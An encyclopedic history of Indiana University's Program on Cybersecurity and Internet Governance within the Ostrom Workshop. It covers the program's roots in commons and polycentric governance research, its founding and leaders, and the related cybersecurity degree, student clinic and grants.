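# Indiana University's Program on Cybersecurity and Internet Governance: its history and people

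## The Ostrom Workshop and the founding of its cybersecurity program

The Program on Cybersecurity and Internet Governance is a research program of the Ostrom Workshop, a research center that the political scientists Vincent and Elinor Ostrom founded at Indiana University Bloomington in 1973. The program's members study computer security and internet governance, meaning the public and private rules, standards and institutions through which people run the internet. Scott Shackelford, a professor of business law, became the program's first director in September 2016.

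The Workshop is the older and much better known of the two. *The Bloomington Workshop* (Walker, 2015) traces its beginnings to the late 1960s, when the Ostroms, a married couple, began to plan a place where colleagues and students could argue and work together. They took the idea of a workshop from time they had spent with a master woodworker in Bloomington, and the Ostrom Workshop's website still explains the name by the model of artisans and apprentices. Elinor Ostrom received the Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences in 2009. In May 2012, the year she died, the university's trustees added both founders' names to what was then the Workshop in Political Theory and Policy Analysis, according to the Indiana Daily Student's *Workshop renamed to honor researchers' career* (2012).

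### Commons and polycentric governance

A commons is a resource, such as a fishery or a groundwater basin, that many people use and that is hard to keep anyone from using. In the cases the Ostroms studied, whatever one user takes is gone for the rest, so each user gains by taking more while the damage falls on everybody. Elinor Ostrom encountered this problem early in her career in California, where water companies, city utilities and others had overdrawn a coastal groundwater basin and seawater was coming in. The water users met monthly in a private association, fought in court, and eventually sought approval from the legislature and voters for a special district to replenish the basin.

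The conventional remedies were to privatize such a resource or put it under government control. Elinor Ostrom disputed this in her 1990 book *Governing the Commons*. According to *About Elinor Ostrom*, a profile from the American Academy of Political and Social Science, she found that groups of users could manage a shared resource themselves, helped by such things as clear boundaries and joint monitoring of bad behavior. She later found that farmer-run irrigation systems in Nepal tended to do better than government-run ones.

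Polycentric governance is a related but older idea in the Ostroms' work. It means governance by many overlapping, partly independent decision-making centers instead of one central authority. Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren introduced the concept in 1961 to describe American metropolitan areas, where dozens of cities, districts and agencies provide public services side by side. Reformers considered this arrangement chaotic and wanted to merge the units. The three scholars replied that formally independent units might still work as a system if they competed, signed contracts with one another and had a forum for settling disputes. Whether they did so in a given place was an empirical question.

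*Using Citizen Surveys to Evaluate the Organization of Policing* (Whitaker, Ostrom and Parks, 1977) describes the first of the 1970s police studies, in Indianapolis. Three small independent cities, Speedway, Beech Grove and Lawrence, bordered the area served by the Indianapolis Police Department. Each had between 12,000 and 16,000 residents and a force of 18 to 25 sworn officers. The Indianapolis department had more than 1,100 officers and served nearly 500,000 people. There was talk of merging the small forces into the large one because they were presumed ineffective.

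The researchers paired each small city with a similar, adjoining Indianapolis neighborhood. All six areas were white, middle-class districts of single-family houses, so the main visible difference within each pair was the police department. The team then surveyed residents, asking whether they had been victims of a crime, how fast the police came, whether there was any follow-up, and how they rated their police. They preferred surveys to police records because departments record crime differently and may change how they record it once somebody uses the figures to grade them.

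The large department did not do better on any indicator. People in the Indianapolis neighborhoods reported more victimization, less assistance, slower responses and less follow-up, and fewer of them called their police outstanding. Cost was harder to judge. Indianapolis spent $21.33 per resident across the whole city, but the researchers thought this figure was misleading for quiet residential areas. Using an allocation formula, they estimated that the city spent $10.72 per resident in the three neighborhoods they studied. The small cities spent $12.76, about a fifth more, and provided better service, so the researchers accepted that the question of efficiency was still open.

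Because the result contradicted most expert advice, the team and its colleagues repeated the study elsewhere. They found the same pattern of effectiveness in Grand Rapids and Nashville, and in Grand Rapids the smaller departments were also cheaper. Residents of the matched areas in those two places reported almost identical rates of being stopped, which suggests that small forces were not winning favor by being lenient. In the Chicago area, the researchers compared two poor, Black villages with three similar neighborhoods inside the city. Chicago spent roughly 14 times as much per head on policing, but its residents were no more likely to report good experiences.

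Smaller departments were not always better. In St. Louis, where the team compared 44 neighborhoods in 1972, departments of 11 to 76 officers often did best. Two thirds of the neighborhoods they served were above average in the share of residents whom the police had assisted, compared with about a third for both the smallest departments and the two largest. The large departments did best on one measure, as fewer of the people they served knew somebody whom the police had mistreated. A later comparison of 80 metropolitan areas found that areas with many separate patrol forces were more efficient, but so were areas where only a few agencies ran the radio systems and crime laboratories. A polycentric arrangement can use small units for work that depends on local knowledge and large ones for work that is cheaper at scale.

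Matching on income and housing cannot remove every difference between people who live in an independent town and people who live across the line in a big city. Whitaker and colleagues also offered their explanation, that small forces know residents better because they put a larger share of their staff on patrol, as a hypothesis still to be tested. *Re-Evaluating Community Policing in a Polycentric System* (2016) treats the Workshop's findings as support for community policing, but it says later research suggests that police forces across the country adopted that approach to little effect. The article attributes this to the interplay of federal, state and local law enforcement. That seriously complicates applying the polycentric idea to a new field, because adding or funding one decision-making center changes what the others do.

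### Why a center for the commons took up the internet

The Workshop had already extended its approach beyond natural resources such as fish and water. In 2006 Elinor Ostrom co-edited a book on knowledge as a commons. Shackelford provided a more direct link. He had written his Cambridge doctoral dissertation on the governance of the global commons, and Ostrom read parts of it, he told the Indiana Daily Student for its article *New Ostrom program assesses issues of cybersecurity*. He had also compared cybersecurity with climate change, as worldwide problems on which many small actors can make a difference while states are still negotiating. The Workshop now describes a similar progression on the program's page, from fisheries and forests to climate change and then to outer space.

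The idea of polycentric governance fits the internet fairly well, because no single authority runs the network. Companies own cables and data centers, technical bodies write standards, and governments pass laws that stop at their borders. The idea of a commons fits less well, because network owners can and do shut out people who have not paid. In the Ostroms' classification of goods, the security of a community is also a public good rather than a commons, since one person's safety does not use up another's. Cybersecurity is therefore closer to the police studies than to the work on fisheries. In 2015 Shackelford's law students did a privacy and security project with Speedway, one of the three towns in the Indianapolis police study.

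The Workshop had no research programs of this sort until it changed its organization. Lee Alston, an economist, became director in August 2014 and was the first holder of the endowed Ostrom Chair, according to the Workshop's introduction to an interview with him. The provost, the university's chief academic officer, had charged him with developing new areas of study from the Ostroms' legacy, securing the Workshop's finances for the long term, aligning its priorities with the campus's strategic plan, and making it the focal point for social science research at Bloomington.

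Alston began by consulting people inside and outside the university. A planning committee listed 81 of them, and a consultant interviewed them between November 2014 and January 2015. Alston himself visited department heads and deans, including the dean of the law school, and contacted a research center at the business school. He wrote in the Ostrom Workshop's newsletter, *Polycentric Circles* (2015), that the reply he heard most often was "Thanks for reaching out." In Indiana University's *Interview with Lee Alston, who recently retired* (2022), he said the Workshop had needed to become more open. Many of its active affiliates in Elinor Ostrom's day had been her co-authors.

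His answer was to divide the work into programs, each on the governance of some area and each under a director who would recruit people and look for grants. The Workshop published fairly loose rules for these programs in its *Strategic Plan 2015–2018*. It defined governance as the formal and informal rules that shape human behavior, which could cover almost any subject. Programs were to take up big questions on which the Workshop might have an advantage over other centers. They would not dictate a research agenda, and the Workshop would not close a program merely for bringing in too little grant money, although it expected all of them to seek funding.

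Alston and his committee proposed to start with two programs, one on natural resources and one on economic, legal and political development, and to add others from the 2017–18 academic year. The candidates were information and innovation, financial organizations, international organizations, public health, and education. Cybersecurity was not among the proposed programs. A year later, as of August 2016, the Workshop had set up or was setting up three programs, on cybersecurity, on natural resources, and on political, economic and legal institutions, according to *Ostrom Workshop*, a page of Indiana University's economics department. The Workshop intended to add more over the next three years, on the governance of data, financial organizations, international organizations, public health and education.

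The cybersecurity program started about a year before the planned expansion, and cybersecurity and data replaced "information and innovation" on the list. The reason was most likely practical. A program needed a director, and in Indiana University's interview Alston names recruitment as the next difficulty after the decision to have programs at all. He had a candidate in Shackelford, who was already on the faculty and already wrote in the Ostroms' terms. In August 2017 the Workshop's newsletter listed directors for natural resources and for cybersecurity, but none yet for the political and economic program, which had been in the plan from the start.

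### The founding and the first year

Shackelford told the Indiana Daily Student in January 2017 that he and Alston had come up with the idea for the program together. His brief account is the only first-hand one of how the idea arose. The program was to draw on the Maurer School of Law, the School of Informatics and Computing, and the Kelley School of Business, where he taught. He called his approach bottom-up, meaning that it started from hardware and worked up through software to national policy. As an example of the questions he had in mind, he cited West Africa, where internet access was spreading ahead of regulation, and asked whether cybercrime would grow with it and what governments and private institutions should do.

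According to his curriculum vitae, Shackelford became director in September 2016 and was to gather a "critical mass" of scholars from the Bloomington and Indianapolis campuses as Workshop Affiliated Faculty, the Workshop's term for professors who join it while keeping their posts elsewhere. He was also to organize monthly seminars, hold occasional conferences, invite visiting scholars and manage a budget for this work. He took a seat on the Workshop's board as well. For the first months he was mostly away on a research fellowship at Harvard, which ran from August 2016 to February 2017. The natural resources program was only a semester older, so he had little to copy, and he told the student paper, "There's not a lot to go by."

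The program held its inaugural colloquium on April 27 and 28, 2017, which the Ostrom Workshop (2017) described in its August newsletter. More than 20 scholars attended from Berkeley, Georgia Tech, the University of Oslo and elsewhere, along with people from Microsoft and civil society groups. Fadi Chehadé, the former head of ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, presented a paper on the future of the "polycentric Internet ecosystem" for the others to critique. Other papers covered critical infrastructure, connected household and industrial devices, international law and the modeling of cyber conflict. At least one session applied Elinor Ostrom's design principles, her list of features common to well-run commons, to problems in cybersecurity.

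The speaker series started more slowly. Shackelford had hoped for a cyber-related talk every month, but the Workshop listed two for that spring, both in April: one by the Russian journalist Andrei Soldatov and one by Jaclyn Kerr of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Professors could apply to join the program by writing to Shackelford and filling out an application.

He also mentioned two larger hopes in January 2017. Work with researchers at the University of Maryland, College Park, might lead to a shared cyber research campus in Washington, D.C., and visitors from Australia had expressed interest in an exchange with the University of Canberra. The Australian contact, or a similar one, did lead to some collaboration. The Ostrom Workshop's *Polycentric Circles* (2019) reported a joint research workshop with the Australian National University, "Making Democracy Harder to Hack," in Washington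 in September 2018, and announced a second one in Canberra for May 2019. These meetings involved a different university and fell short of a standing exchange. The same newsletter describes the program meeting in Washington but doesn't mention a shared campus there. That omission is only weak evidence, so the fate of the Maryland plan remains unclear.

Alston's wider plan also turned out differently from the forecast. By January 2019 the Workshop had four programs. The fourth, on data, began in November 2017 under Angie Raymond. The Workshop's website listed seven programs in 2025. The newer ones cover the commons, food and farming, and space. They do not include programs on financial organizations, international organizations, public health or education, which were all on the 2015 and 2016 lists.

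### Which unit is which

Six bodies at Indiana University often come up in connection with cybersecurity, and several have had the same leaders. Shackelford has led four of them at one time or another: the Workshop, the cybersecurity program, the Center for Applied Cybersecurity Research (CACR) and the cybersecurity degree. But the six are separate and do different work.

| Unit | What it is | Place in the university |
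|---|---|---|
| Ostrom Workshop (the Workshop) | Research center on governance, dating from 1973; awards no degrees | Under the Office of the Vice Provost for Research |
| Program on Cybersecurity and Internet Governance (the cybersecurity program) | Research program with seminars, visitors and conferences, since September 2016 | Part of the Workshop |
| Program on Data Management and Information Governance (the data program) | Research program on the governance of data, since November 2017 | Part of the Workshop, separate from the cybersecurity program |
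| Center for Applied Cybersecurity Research (CACR) | Research and service center with its own staff, 12 people when Shackelford took over in July 2022 | Outside the Workshop |
| M.S. in Cybersecurity Risk Management (the cybersecurity degree) | Master's degree | Joint offering of the business, law and computing schools |
| IU Cybersecurity Clinic (the clinic) | Students help local governments and other small organizations with their security; the university announced it in 2019 | Separate from the degree, though close to it |

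## Scott Shackelford, Angie Raymond and their colleagues

According to his curriculum vitae, Shackelford earned a bachelor's degree in economics and political science at Indiana in 2005 and, as an undergraduate, taught weekly support classes for more than 300 business law and economics students. He then took a master's degree in international relations at Cambridge and a law degree at Stanford. Indiana's Kelley School of Business hired him as an assistant professor in July 2010, almost two years before he completed his Cambridge doctorate.

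Shackelford's dissertation, *Governing the Global Commons in International Law and Relations*, was about areas outside any state's territory, such as the high seas and outer space. Elinor Ostrom read parts of it. He continued to use her ideas, and by 2013 he was proposing a polycentric approach to weapons and debris in orbit. In 2014, as a fellow at Stanford's Hoover Institution, he studied how national cybersecurity strategies could contribute to "cyber peace," his term for the goal of an internet that is stable and secure as well as free from attacks.

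His course on cybersecurity law included consulting projects for the Indiana Office of Technology. He also worked with his colleagues Sumit Ganguly and David Bosco and an outside institute to develop a training program for U.S. Army captains and majors, which had 23 participants in 2016 and 33 in 2017. He created a final cybersecurity project for a joint program with the Army that brought in people from the town of Speedway, the Indiana National Guard, U.S. Cyber Command and NATO. He lists all of this as teaching for the business school, separately from his work for the cybersecurity program.

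### Shackelford's appointments

Between 2016 and 2025 Shackelford took on one post after another, usually without giving up the last.

| Post | Start | End, or latest listing |
|---|---|---|
| Director of the cybersecurity program | September 2016 | Listed in October 2024 |
| Chair of the cybersecurity degree | June 2017 | Ended June 2022 |
| Acting director of the Workshop | August 1, 2019 | Ended November 30, 2019 |
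| Executive director of the Workshop | December 1, 2019 | Listed in December 2025 |
| Executive director of CACR | July 1, 2022 | Listed in December 2025 |
| Associate vice president and vice chancellor for research | August 4, 2025 | Listed in November 2025 |

Leadership of the Workshop changed when Lee Alston stepped down after five years to return to teaching and research, according to WISH-TV's *IU's Ostrom Workshop names executive director*. Shackelford dates his permanent appointment to December 1, 2019, but the Indiana Daily Student's *IU's Ostrom Workshop appoints new executive director* (2020) gives February 3, 2020. The student paper relied on a university press release, so the later date is probably that of the announcement.

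As executive director, he chaired the Workshop's internal and external boards and managed its staff with a deputy director. He revived an advisory council, started a podcast and organized events for the tenth anniversary of Elinor Ostrom's Nobel Prize. The Workshop had for many years hosted working groups, in which people with a common interest discuss one another's research, and he started new ones.

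Shackelford kept the cybersecurity program throughout, a departure from Alston's time. In January 2019, five different people served as the Workshop's director and four program directors. By October 2024, Shackelford was both executive director and head of the cybersecurity program, as Indiana University's directory page, *Vincent and Elinor Ostrom Workshop in Political Theory & Policy Analysis*, shows. The data, environmental and political economy programs each had their own director.

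Shackelford describes part of his task at CACR as finding new partners across Indiana. He had been a senior fellow at the center since 2011 when he took it over. His five years as chair of the cybersecurity degree were just ending, and he became a full professor the same month.

The 2025 appointment moved him into the university's administration. The Ostrom Workshop announced on August 11 that he had won the post in an internal search and had started a week earlier. He reports jointly to Russell Mumper, the university's vice president for research, and David Reingold, the chancellor of the Bloomington campus. According to the Indiana Daily Student's *Who's who in IU's administration?*, his duties include fostering large research projects, guiding changes to the rules for tenure and promotion, and helping make decisions about research space. He is also one of five administrators in the chancellor's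 cabinet.

### Angie Raymond and the data program

Angie Raymond and Shackelford share a home department, Business Law and Ethics at the Kelley School, and have written a textbook and several articles together. Raymond directs the data program, not its sister cybersecurity program. Indiana University's page *Angie Raymond* listed her with that title in January 2019, October 2024 and December 2025.

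Raymond specializes in online dispute resolution, in which people settle disputes through a website or other software instead of in court. She wrote her doctoral thesis on it at Queen Mary, University of London, examining how policy could manage bias, partiality and dependence in online justice. This is a practical problem when, for example, a company runs the site that hears its own customers' complaints. She has also written on privacy, international finance and the governance of data and AI, and has taught as an adjunct at Indiana's law school.

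The data program aims to bring scholars, policymakers and people from industry together and turn research into policy. It covers the rules and procedures organizations use to manage the information they hold. This overlaps with cybersecurity, since a city that collects data about its residents must also protect it. Raymond's program addresses who may use the data and for what, questions that remain even when the data is secure.

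Its closest link to the Ostroms is a framework for data commons, which are pools of data that the contributors or users govern together. According to the Ostrom Workshop's *Data Management & Information Governance*, Raymond's group turned Elinor Ostrom's principles into questions for people setting one up, such as how members will make decisions and how they will keep a conflict from breaking up the group. Unlike with fish or groundwater, one person's use of data doesn't leave less for the next, so the difficulty lies more in agreeing on permission and on who benefits.

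The program also helps local governments plan "smart city" projects, which use sensors and data to run public services. In its Data Strategy Lab, faculty and staff are to supervise students, whom the lab pays to help organizations that cannot afford a data strategy of their own. The lab resembles the clinic, but it belongs to the data program and deals with the use of data as a whole. The Workshop describes the lab mostly as a plan and names no clients, so it is hard to judge how much the lab has done. The Workshop calls another effort, a working group on connected communities, "not as active as it could be."

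Raymond also has partners abroad, including the Datasphere Initiative, which is building a global network of organizations concerned with data. It agreed to look for joint projects with the Workshop, including work on the terms people use for data communities.

### Blockchain and other joint work

The two programs began working together within a year of the data program's founding. One of their shared projects was the Blockchain Governance Initiative. A blockchain is a digital ledger of which many computers keep matching copies, so that no single owner can quietly change an entry. Blockchains are an obvious subject for people who study polycentric governance, because the participants need a way to agree on rules and settle disputes without a central authority. They are also relevant to both programs, since companies and governments were considering them for security, as in voting and medical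 devices, and for keeping records, as in land registries and supply chains.

The programs held a roundtable on the initiative on October 24, 2018, as part of a campus reading group called Cookies and Hard Problems. In 2021, Raymond and three co-authors published an article on disputes in global supply chains that run on a blockchain, and designed a way to resolve them within the ledger. Shackelford and Michael Mattioli published an article the same year on small electricity grids that use blockchain. Both articles fit the initiative's theme, but it is unclear whether either came out of it.

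In 2026 the Ostrom Workshop still listed the initiative among its active working groups. The listing is weak evidence of activity, because the entry still says the initiative "will be" a partnership between the programs. The entry for another group, on cyber peace, also repeats a text from January 2019 almost word for word, including a forecast of cybercrime losses for 2021.

A conference on smart cities was also held in October 2018. The Ostrom Workshop reported that the participants agreed to form a Smart Regions Collaborative of universities and companies and to meet every year, first at Virginia Tech in 2019 and then, tentatively, at Villanova and Georgia Tech. Shackelford and Raymond also started a Cyber Ethics and Technology Society, which was to hold career panels for students. They hoped the business, law and computing schools and CACR would join as partners.

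### Other colleagues

Several other people recur in the program's work, though most of them have their main post elsewhere.

Isak Nti Asare is one of the clinic's leaders, alongside Shackelford. He and Rachel Dockery wrote a 2022 article on AI and human rights with Shackelford and Raymond. Dockery and Shackelford alone wrote an earlier article on governing AI.

Eytan Tepper is a research professor who directs the university's Space Governance Lab and is affiliated with the Workshop. He has a doctorate from McGill University's Institute of Air and Space Law, according to the Ostrom Workshop, and he runs a short course of study in space cybersecurity for the Kelley School. His field is close to space law, where Shackelford started, and satellites have since connected it to computer security.

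The Workshop lists Fred Cate, a law professor at Indiana, as one of more than 200 collaborators, so the listing alone doesn't show how closely he has worked with the cybersecurity program.

The Ostrom Workshop has few researchers of its own in this area. In May 2025 it listed 11 staff members, several in finance, events or administration. Two were postdoctoral researchers in related fields, Casey Kim in technology governance and Patricia Vargas-Léon in cybersecurity. The program therefore depends heavily on professors from other parts of the university, and on somebody who can persuade them to take part.

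### Several posts in one pair of hands

Shackelford was that person for most of this period, and there is a reasonable case for the arrangement. The cybersecurity program has no degree of its own and little staff. From 2017 to 2022 Shackelford, its director, also chaired a degree that joined the three schools the program hoped to draw from. After that he led CACR, which has its own staff. He could presumably connect students, professors and clients without negotiating with other directors.

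How much this mattered is uncertain. The blockchain roundtable and the smart cities conference both took place in 2018, when Alston ran the Workshop and Shackelford and Raymond each ran one program, so two willing directors were enough to arrange each event. The partnership with CACR that they hoped for in 2019 would be a better test, because Shackelford later led CACR, but there is no evidence of whether it happened.

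The arrangement also weakened oversight of the cybersecurity program. Until 2019, the program's head, who managed its budget, worked under a separate Workshop director. After that, he held both positions. The advisory council provides some outside scrutiny by reviewing the Workshop's policies and advising on hiring, but Shackelford had re-created the council and chaired the Workshop's boards. Nobody appears to have alleged that he favored his own program.

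The clearest drawback is the uncertainty since August 2025, when Shackelford became vice chancellor and the leadership of the Workshop, the cybersecurity program and CACR all came into question at once. In its announcement, the Workshop did not name a successor or say whether he would give up any of his posts. In December 2025, Indiana University's page *Scott Shackelford* still listed him as executive director of both the Workshop and CACR and as academic director of the clinic. It did not list his new job, so the university had probably not updated it since the summer.

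The evidence from 2026 doesn't show who now leads the Ostrom Workshop or the cybersecurity program. The Workshop revised its leadership directory and Raymond's profile within a minute of each other on April 22, according to its site index. The changes were probably connected, but they could have been a new title or just a new telephone number. Shackelford's profile, last revised in November 2025, remained in the leadership section. That section also includes outside scholars such as Edella Schlager of the University of Arizona, so his presence there doesn't prove he was still a director. By August 2026 the Workshop's *Meet our directors and advisors* described the directors as experts in economics, law, ethics, natural resources and technology, but didn't name them.

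In 2026 Shackelford and Raymond were still among the contacts for a Workshop group on law, economics and technology. Shackelford may also have gained some authority over the Workshop. In 2019 it belonged to the office of the campus's vice provost for research, whose interim head, Jeff Zaleski, publicly welcomed Shackelford's appointment. By November 2025 the campus had three vice provosts, none of them for research, and Shackelford was its vice chancellor for research. If the Workshop moved to his office along with the rest of the vice provost's work, its next director will report to him.

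## The cybersecurity degree and the student clinic

The Ostrom Workshop awards no degrees, so its cybersecurity program reaches students through other parts of the university. The program was linked to the M.S. in Cybersecurity Risk Management mainly through Shackelford, who chaired the degree from June 2017 to June 2022 while he directed the program. The Workshop also houses the clinic, and the program's website advertises a federal scholarship whose recipients must take part in it.

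### A degree from three schools

The degree began in fall 2017. Inside INdiana Business' *IU Adding Cybersecurity Masters* said the degree would focus on policy, legal and ethical problems in several industries, with professors from the Kelley School of Business, the Maurer School of Law and what is now the Luddy School of Informatics, Computing, and Engineering. Each school already had its own cybersecurity certificates, and Shackelford said in a sponsored article on Cybersecurity Dive that the university had built the degree on them.

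As the first chair, Shackelford developed the proposals for the residential and online versions and managed both with the degree's staff. He also designed the final course, a capstone in which students advise a real client. The other required courses cover secure computing, business risk management, and law. The degree requires 30 credits, and Indiana University's *Make a difference in the fight against cyber attacks* estimates the total cost at $25,000 for Indiana residents and $43,000 for everyone else.

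Fred Cate, who was the first director of CACR and taught cybersecurity law at Indiana long before the degree existed, has given a clear argument for combining the three fields. In Practice Source's *Students in nation's first cybersecurity law program provide legal advice*, he says that the main difficulty in cybersecurity is how people and organizations behave, more than the technology. If he is right, graduates need to understand incentives and legal duties as well as networks. Students who mainly want technical training can take a separate master's degree in secure computing.

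When Apu Kapadia succeeded Shackelford as chair, the cybersecurity program lost its most direct influence over the degree. The university's 2025–26 bulletin, *Programs by Campus*, lists the three schools and the University Graduate School as the degree's providers, but not the Workshop.

### From Speedway to a clinic

The clinic grew out of the law school course in which Shackelford's students worked with the town of Speedway in 2015. The Indiana Office of Technology, the state government's IT agency, was a partner. The students examined the town's SCADA systems, which let operators monitor and control physical equipment such as pumps remotely. They also reviewed passwords, remote access, disaster recovery plans, and employees' use of their own phones and laptops. They looked for single points of failure, parts whose breakdown would stop everything else. Shackelford later described the project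 in an article that Stanford's Center for Internet and Society republished in part.

The students then researched which state and federal laws applied to the town. They used the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary guide from a U.S. standards agency, as the baseline for their advice. They advised the town to put all its procedures for the control systems in writing, train employees better, adopt a policy for lost or stolen phones, and add a privacy notice to official emails. Most of the advice concerned procedures rather than equipment, so a small town could afford to follow it.

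In September 2016, the month he took over the cybersecurity program, Shackelford defined a cybersecurity clinic in *Zoom Inside* as a team of computer science, law and business students who carry out a supervised consulting project. Its clients would be organizations that get little help elsewhere, such as local governments, schools and small businesses. He contrasted this with law school clinics that handle a single issue, such as privacy. At the time, he used "clinic" to mean the capstone of the planned degree, but the university later made the clinic a separate undertaking.

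Indiana University announced the clinic on July 2, 2019, as Kate Polit reported for the trade publication MeriTalk. The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation gave $340,000, and the Indiana Economic Development Corporation, a state agency, agreed to match up to $225,000, for a total of up to $565,000. The university called the clinic the only one of its kind to focus on local and state organizations, according to Inside INdiana Business' *IU Launches Cybersecurity Clinic*.

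That focus was deliberate. Foresman (2019), in *Cybersecurity clinic at Indiana U. positions itself as regional hub*, described the Midwest's local agencies and businesses as a largely under-resourced niche. A town or county hospital holds sensitive records and may run essential services, but it often can't pay a consultant. Cate, then the university's vice president for research, said the clinic was meant to meet this need and to train future professionals.

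### A client project, step by step

An organization that wants help sends an email and fills out an application, and a representative replies. Anyone may apply, but the clinic gives priority to critical infrastructure and to community organizations with few resources, according to *Indiana University Cybersecurity Clinic*, a fact sheet from the U.S. Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The clinic doesn't respond to emergencies. IU Cybersecurity Clinic's *Application Submitted* refers organizations under attack to state and federal agencies and offers help with their processes afterward.

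Students apply too, and they do not need a background in science or technology. Alongside the client work, they take a three-credit course on risk management frameworks, cybersecurity and privacy law, and incident handling, according to Indiana University Maurer School of Law's *Cybersecurity Clinic*. Students in the cybersecurity degree can count the clinic toward any concentration, and law students can use it to meet their practical skills requirement.

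The clinic has a waiting list. Isak Nti Asare, its executive director, said in ABC57's *How IU's Cybersecurity Clinic is addressing 'cyber hygiene' while training students* that the staff first try to understand a client's circumstances. They then match the client with at least one faculty member and a team of about four to six students, who work on whatever the client needs for 14 to 16 weeks. Much of the work is online, though students have some money for travel.

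In fall 2025, Asare's class worked with nonprofits and local governments in the Indiana Uplands, a rural region in the south of the state. The work was part of Sustaining Hoosier Communities, a program in which the university's Center for Rural Engagement pairs classes with Indiana communities, so these clients may not have come through the application form. The program's other projects included floodplain planning in Jasper and a health department's "food as medicine" pilot (Indiana Daily Student, 2025).

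According to the IU Center for Rural Engagement's *IU Cybersecurity Clinic helps rural organizations strengthen digital security*, small teams each spent the semester with one organization, meeting its leaders, assessing its risks, and recommending changes to its policies, procedures and plans for a cyber incident. Josh Bruns, a graduate student, worked with a client that the center identifies only as "WCCF." He said one of the main lessons was how to talk with people without technical training. He tried to listen to them and fit the policies to their business rather than give them "cookie-cutter solutions."

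A client's budget limits what a team can usefully recommend. Liam Kruis, an undergraduate who assessed a small local nonprofit, told ABC57 that his client could afford few security tools. He therefore separated the steps it could take immediately from those it could take later.

The center describes the Uplands advice only in general terms, but an earlier project in the same region had a more specific result. In spring 2024, a student team helped the city of Jasper decide how to choose an emergency alert system. Such a system must reach residents quickly, but buying one from an outside company exposes the city to that company's security weaknesses. According to the IU Center for Rural Engagement's *Student Spotlight* (2024), the students consulted officials and residents and wrote a rubric for scoring vendors' cybersecurity. Jasper can use the rubric for other vendors too, so it is more useful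 than a verdict on one product. The center doesn't report which system the city bought or whether officials used the rubric to score the bidders.

### Partners, grants and the state contract

In 2021 Indiana joined the University of California, Berkeley, MIT and several other institutions in founding the Consortium of Cybersecurity Clinics, a network that helps universities start and run clinics. Craig Newmark Philanthropies, the foundation of Craigslist's founder, pledged the consortium $1.725 million over three years, according to Indiana University's *IU's Cybersecurity Clinic to help colleges and universities build cybersecurity clinics* (2022). Indiana's part was to write a toolkit for colleges that wanted to open a clinic. The members were to propose projects and vote on how to spend the gift, so Indiana can have received only part of it.

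In October 2023, the Ostrom Workshop announced a $500,000 grant for the Indiana clinic from Google's philanthropic arm. The clinic then had about 40 graduate students. It planned to open an undergraduate section and recruit about 40 more students over the following year. Google also offered mentors, scholarships for its own cybersecurity certificate, and security keys, small devices used to prove identity at login. According to the announcement, the Workshop was the clinic's administrative home. Clients that semester included the Bloomington Fire Department and the Monroe County Clerk's Office.

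CACR had meanwhile taken on a much larger job for the state. In October 2022 the Indiana Office of Technology hired CACR and Purdue University's cyberTAP unit to assess local governments' defenses over four years, according to Route Fifty's *State, universities team up for local gov cyber assessments* (2022). The $4 million award apparently covered both universities. The assessments are free. A local government answers a questionnaire and meets with university staff, who then give it recommendations, according to the office's *IOT Cybersecurity*.

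Shackelford, who by then directed both CACR and the Workshop, expected nearly 400 assessments and thought many would lead to clinic projects. CACR and Purdue find the weaknesses and students help repair them, which is a sensible division of labor. But the assessments went slowly. By December 2024, about halfway through the contract, the universities had finished nearly 100 of at least 342 due through 2026, according to 953 WIKI's *IOT & IDEM Expand Cybersecurity Assessment Program with Purdue and IU*. The state had also added drinking water and wastewater systems to the job.

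Neither CACR nor the clinic appears to have reported how many assessments became student projects. The clinic takes only about 20 clients a year, so if a quarter of the 342 asked for help, they would fill all its places for more than four years.

Some clients are abroad. The clinic has worked on cybersecurity in Ghana and advised policymakers in Macedonia, and in fall 2024 law professor Asaf Lubin's students advised Kosovo on its national cybersecurity legislation. Little of this work visibly involves AI. Jake George, a recent graduate of the cybersecurity degree, told ABC57 that attackers were becoming more capable with AI tools, but neither he nor Asare described a client project about AI. Lubin supervised six students who wrote a report for the U.S. State Department on the human rights benefits and risks of 19 technologies, including AI. They wrote it through the IU Diplomacy Lab, which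 is separate from the clinic.

### The scholarship and the space course

The cybersecurity program's website describes the IU Cybersecurity Scholarship Program, part of the federal CyberCorps scheme. Ostrom Workshop's *IU Cybersecurity Scholarship Program (IUCSP)* warns applicants that it is not a degree. It gives students two years of tuition, fees and stipends while they study for a degree elsewhere in the university. In return, they must keep a 3.4 grade average, complete both the clinic and the capstone, spend a summer as a government intern, and then work for two years in the federal executive branch. Anyone who drops out must repay the money.

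The National Science Foundation pays for the scholarships. Bikoff (2021) puts its 2020 grant at $2.25 million, but Grantome, a database of research awards, lists $1,214,381 for August 2020 to July 2025. The foundation pays some grants in installments, so the smaller figure may be only what it had released by then. The plan was to support 16 students. The first three started in 2021. Two were undergraduates in computer science and one was a master's student in secure computing, so none was in the cybersecurity degree. A staff member of a security center at the Luddy School managed the project, so the Workshop's role is unclear beyond the website and Shackelford, who spoke for the scholarship in 2021 as both the Workshop's executive director and the degree's chair.

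In 2023 the Workshop's space governance program, a sister program of the cybersecurity program, added a short course on the security of satellites and other space systems. Eytan Tepper announced it as the first academic program of its kind in the country and cited Russia's cyberattacks on commercial space services during the war in Ukraine. The course ran online for ten weeks, from September 11 to November 13. Tuition was $3,995, though the Workshop said many full and partial scholarships were available. Participants could earn credit toward a Kelley School certificate or the cybersecurity degree. It is the only course the Workshop promoted as its own that could count toward the degree.

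### Counting students and clients

In 2026, Asare said the clinic served eight to ten clients a semester. Each client has one team of four to six students, so the clinic would have 32 to 60 students at a time. Its 2023 plan would have brought the total to about 80. The clinic may have fallen short of that, or the plan may have counted students over a whole year.

The consortium's totals are larger but harder to interpret. Claremont Graduate University's *The Consortium of Cybersecurity Clinics 2025 Highlights* (2026) reports 56 clinics, 2,238 students and 713 client organizations for 2025. Dakota State University's *DSU celebrates five years of the Consortium of Cybersecurity Clinics* (2026) reports that by July 2026 there were 60 clinics in eight countries, which had trained more than 3,700 students and served more than 900 organizations since 2021. If both client figures are right, the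 clinics served about 190 organizations in all the other years combined. That seems low, since Indiana alone takes about 20 a year. The 713 may be a running total, or the consortium may have changed how it counts.

All these figures measure activity. Claremont Graduate University also credits the clinics with reducing their clients' exposure to threats, but it gives no measurement. Nobody appears to have published how many of the Indiana clinic's clients followed the students' advice or whether they had fewer security incidents afterward. The scholarship grant included a plan to evaluate how well its parts worked, including the clinic's teaching, but that evaluation concerned student training.

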